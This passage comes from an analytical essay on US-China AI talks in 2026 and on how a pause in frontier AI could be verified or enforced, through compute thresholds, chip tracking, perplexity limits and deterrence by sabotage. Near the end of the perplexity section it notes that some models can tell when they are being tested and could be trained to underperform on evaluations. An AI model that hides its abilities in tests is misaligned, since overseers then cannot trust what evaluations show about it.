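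This understanding goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it probably changes little for the American military, because a Pentagon directive already requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The Pentagon has also objected to a firmer rule set by someone else. Early in 2026 it fell out with Anthropic, partly because the company refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

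| Commitment | Who announced it | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on "super intelligence" | Both governments, September | Whether the November session took place |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | Which incidents count, who staffs it and what follows an alert |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent, 10 November | Whether it has begun |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, 20 November | What they are |
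| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent, 20 November | Which decisions count, and how involved the humans must be |

### Whether anything binding has changed

None of these five commitments limits what a company in either country may build, and none sets a threshold, provides for inspections or attaches a penalty. A government could therefore keep all five and still race to superintelligence as fast as its supply of chips allowed.

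The American restriction on chips was the only measure from that week with legal force. It came out on the same day as the article in *Qiushi* warning that AI might escape human control and could threaten human survival. A Chinese official could have read about both that morning and concluded that the United States wanted more of the technology for itself.

The restriction could slow China down directly, which might make the world safer if China would otherwise have been careless. But it is also meant to widen the gap between the two countries. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a fairly wide gap makes it easier to persuade the leader to pause but harder to persuade the laggard. So the restriction helps an agreement only if the United States is willing to give up some of its lead for safety.

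At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His stated reason is very direct evidence that fear of falling behind speeds up AI races. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi gives up less by taking his position, because China is behind and a global limit would hold back the leader first. China hasn't offered to restrict its own companies' most advanced work either.

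The talks had some value, because officials who have met several times can reach each other more easily in an emergency. Analysts told ABC News in September that substantial cooperation was unlikely soon but that modest steps could lead to deeper ties. Both governments are still racing about as hard as they were in January.

### Danger or trade

Trade diplomacy explains much of how these talks came about. Two economic officials led them as part of a tariff negotiation. The presidents needed things to announce at three summits in seven months, and a dialogue on AI is easy to agree to, sounds important and offends no industry. In Shenzhen, Trump mentioned super intelligence and farm products in the same sentence. The two governments have also treated technology as something to bargain with. In the trade truce of late 2025, China suspended new controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need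 for magnets and electronics, and the United States suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

But trade alone wouldn't explain why the two sides chose an alert channel and pre-release testing, which make sense mainly for people who expect accidents or attacks. Negotiators who only wanted something to announce could have set up a forum on AI and economic growth. The timing also fits concern about these risks, since the freeze ended about a month after Anthropic restricted Mythos. That may be a coincidence, because Trump and Xi had been planning the Beijing visit since the previous autumn, but the planned visit doesn't explain why AI was on the agenda.

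The danger they recognised seems to be mostly misuse and misunderstanding. Bessent talked about attacks on banks, dangerous Chinese models and preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Each government can fear all of these without thinking that its own AI might turn on it. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported Bessent as saying that either side should be able to warn the other about serious incidents involving "its models". Such a channel at least implies that a government's own models could go wrong. That is the closest either government has come to acting on the belief that matters most to whether shared recognition of the danger could slow the race, but it falls far short of slowing down.

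A trade dispute would help to separate the two explanations. If the trade talks broke down and the AI dialogue continued, that would be good evidence that both governments wanted the dialogue for its own sake. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, with the tariff cuts unfinished and the future of the truce undecided. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip restrictions as a further strain.

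## Whether a slowdown could be checked or enforced

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has agreed to let the other inspect what its companies are building. Two governments that both fear a catastrophe may still race if neither can check what the other is doing.

Even weak checks can help. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is honestly pausing, and sends inspectors who would catch a cheat one time in three. If they find nothing, the chance that the rival is honest rises to 60%, roughly the confidence a state needed at C = 2 in the earlier example with W = 1. The inspectors would have to catch three cheats in four to raise it to 80%, the figure in Grace's trust game. A government that fears catastrophe more needs less confidence in its rival, so it can accept weaker checks.

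AI is hard to inspect, though. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes a June report in which Anthropic called training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Anthropic added that whoever quietly carried on while others paused could take the lead, and that the checks for missile treaties took decades to build. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can collapse if one side can cheat for long enough before its rival notices. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a ban that had no inspections.

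### What inspectors would check

The most detailed plan for enforcing a slowdown comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they would probably delay superintelligence by a couple of years.

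The first step is to find the data centres. Countries would have to report them, but the plan doesn't rely on their honesty, since China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites using supply records, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers, and inspectors could demand to visit suspicious ones. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

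Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so the coalition could track new ones from the factory. It would also have to find the chips that people already own, because a secret project could need only a small share of the world's total. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were training new models or just running existing ones. At first, they would need continuing physical access. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking, but they aren't ready yet.

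The third check is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The limit on chips supports the limit on training. An H100 running at about half its top speed does roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Several open models available in 2025 already exceeded the upper training limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴.

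The fourth check is on research, because better algorithms would let people build more capable models without exceeding the limit. The plan would ban research that advances general AI or makes violations harder to detect, while allowing work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research.

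The plan describes its own drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets, and governments could abuse the power to track researchers. A country that abandoned the agreement could also start training straight away, because the chips would still exist. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay this by a decade or more, but people would then lose the AI they already use.

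Much of the equipment needed to check a slowdown hasn't been built yet. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, responded to the employees' letter on pacing with 23 recommendations to the US government. They include a consortium to develop verification technology, hardware for testing that technology, and one data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify. The institute also wants intelligence agencies to get better at monitoring foreign computing, which wouldn't need China's consent.

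### When less computing is enough

Figures that Anthropic released on 4 December 2026 make limits on computation look less reliable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

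A rule that starts at 10²⁶ would therefore miss some of the world's most capable models. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to ITHome's *Anthropic Says Most Claude Models This Year Used Under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. The recommendation is more believable because McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, since the company thinks it trains more efficiently.

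The MIRI limit is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of 10²⁶, so it would probably still have stopped these models. But in a few years, people will be able to build more capable models below that limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. If the requirement fell to a tenth each year, that would happen in two years.

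Smaller training runs are also much easier to hide. Doing 10²⁶ operations in three months takes about 26,000 H100s running at half speed, but 10²⁴ takes only about 260. Those 260 would cost around $8 million at the 2025 price and fit in an ordinary commercial building. Checking satellite images and electricity bills works well for finding enormous data centres, but much less well for finding one that size.

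The pseudonymous LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's figures really bad news for agreements that depend on checking computation (*backslashN's Shortform*). One earlier proposal assumed that publishing new algorithms would be safe because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. A reply pointed out that the figures cover "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have used more.

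Chips still matter. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers have to run a great many experiments to find an efficient method. Monitoring the big data centres could therefore slow the discovery of better algorithms, even if it couldn't stop a small group from using existing ones.

The figures make the ban on research much more important, and that ban is probably the hardest part of the MIRI plan to check. Research ideas are easy to hide because they can fit in a notebook, and interviews only expose secret work if someone talks. If AI systems take over most AI research, a secret project would also need fewer people, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers.

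The plan also assumes that governments will act before anyone trains an AI that is dangerous simply to run, or that can do much of the work of AI research. After that, inspectors would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones, which would be far more intrusive. Amodei's account of AI systems helping to build their successors suggests that this deadline is very close, if it hasn't already passed.

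### Perplexity as a limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes limiting how well a model has learned, regardless of how much computation it took. He would measure this by perplexity, a score that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. Labs would agree not to go past a certain score until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

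Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, and a lower score is better. Suppose a model gave the next three words in a passage probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛. Multiplying these gives 1/64, whose cube root is ¼, and the perplexity is 1 divided by that, or 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

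An efficient lab can't get round such a limit by training more cheaply, which is a real advantage over counting operations. But researchers take the measurement after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later, and Kaplan's main criticism is that a lot of capability comes from that stage. These comparisons, on Anthropic's own index of capability, come from Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*:

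| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | Roughly the same | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Better for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

The scores are only roughly comparable because the tests used different settings, but OpenAI's own graph supports the same point. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but hardly slowed OpenAI's other releases in that time.

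Kaplan warns that a limit would lead labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Labs could also develop better training methods while they wait. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, worry that these methods would pile up unused. A spy could steal them, or a company could use them all at once if it decided to cheat or once the limit loosened.

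Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. That trick would be easy to notice, but auditors would have to read a company's training code and data to catch subtler ones. Pachocki doesn't say in his proposal who the auditors would be.

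Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much a perplexity limit might slow progress. The study covered 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If that carried over to the leading labs, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Even at half speed, labs would have to keep to the limit for two years to gain the extra year that Amodei wants. The real effect could well be smaller, because labs would work harder on everything the limit didn't cover.

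Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be good, because improving a flawed standard is easier than starting without one. This seems right for companies that want to slow down and mainly need to reassure each other. It is less convincing for the United States and China, because each would have to let the other's auditors, or somebody both trusted, examine its unfinished models, and each would have a strong incentive to look for loopholes.

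Anthropic would rather measure what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI they do themselves. Independent evaluators would work inside the labs. Together, these measures cover much more of what makes AI dangerous, but some models can tell when someone is testing them, and a company that wanted a low score might train its model to do badly.

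A different approach limits the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, and lets them use the rest for safety or serving customers. This requires deciding what counts as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend including doubtful cases, since a company would otherwise relabel its research. This limit would be easier for companies to accept than a complete ban, but harder to check, because inspectors would need to know what every large experiment was for.

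### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Most of these checks need the rival's cooperation, but deterrence may not. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if a state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly spoiling training runs, move on to cyberattacks on power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. The paper argues that if each state expected this, none would make a bid for dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

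This kind of restraint doesn't require rivals to share a recognition of the danger, or to believe that they could lose control of AI. Suppose two rivals each value winning at W = 1, and one is about to win. The other gets 0 if it does nothing, and 0.5 if sabotage restores an even contest. Sabotage with a 40% chance of working is therefore worth 0.2 to it, and it will attack if it expects to lose less than that from retaliation. This calculation doesn't include C, the loss from a catastrophe, so a government that thought superintelligence was perfectly safe would still attack under these conditions, purely from fear of falling behind.

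Fear of catastrophe gives the trailing state a further reason to sabotage the leader. If the trailing state also thinks the leader's project has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe, with C = 4, and that an even contest would be safe, the same sabotage is worth 0.52. So a government that comes to recognise the danger might become more careful with its own AI and also more willing to attack another state's.

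To stop the leader from racing, the threat of sabotage has to be either very reliable or very destructive. If winning is worth 1, a leader that holds back can expect 0.5 from an even contest. If it races and faces a 40% chance of sabotage that sends it back to an even contest, it can expect 0.8, so it races. To deter it, a successful attack would have to do further damage worth 0.75. If sabotage worked 90% of the time, further damage of about 0.06 would be enough.

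Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. A government can see a missile launch, but it may not know how close a rival is to superintelligence and can't be sure that sabotage would do more than delay the project. David Abecassis, who later co-wrote the MIRI agreement, argued that the scheme didn't yet meet the conditions for deterrence. States need a line that everyone can see and that leaves time to act. If the line is the point where AI starts improving itself rapidly, a rival may notice too late to act.

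Anthropic's figures strengthen these objections. The less computation a strong model needs, the more places there are to train it, and the less a saboteur gains by destroying any one of them. A government can also copy a finished model to another site before an attack. But a project that wants to stay ahead still needs many chips for its research, and its biggest data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Sabotage could probably slow a leading project for a while, but it is much less likely to stop a determined government permanently.

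### When fear of a gap leads to an attack

The fear that is supposed to make sabotage a deterrent could also start a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that scholars since Thucydides have seen shifts in power as a cause of war. A sudden leap in AI could shift power faster than anything before it. A state that expects to be helpless in two years has a reason to strike first, even if its rival has no plans to attack. Patell and Guest worry about the same thing when they propose that the United States show restraint.

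States have occasionally attacked to stop a rival from getting a new weapon. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. But the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, even though the United States was far stronger and China had no bomb to retaliate with. Today both countries have nuclear weapons, so a missile strike on a data centre would be extremely risky. Leaders would probably order one only if they felt sure that they were about to lose everything and that the strike would work.

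Secret sabotage is a more likely start, because it looks cheap and the attacker can deny it, but it can still escalate. Rendall and colleagues note that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised its forces, so both sides could go to war expecting to win. They also fear that a weaker state losing ground might let AI make nuclear launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of that decision.

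One side might also attack because it wrongly believed the other was ahead, the same false belief behind the missile gap. Inspections could prevent that mistake. But if they showed that the rival really was close to superintelligence, they might provoke an attack, just as Tan expects such news to make the side that is behind rush. Inspections are therefore safer if they start early, while neither side is close.

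The MIRI plan relies on threats as well. Its penalties start with diplomacy and sanctions, but if a country kept working towards superintelligence, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The difference is that every country would know in advance what would trigger these penalties. Inspectors can look for a banned training run or an undeclared cluster of chips, whereas a frightened government would have to judge for itself whether a rival was "close to dominance".
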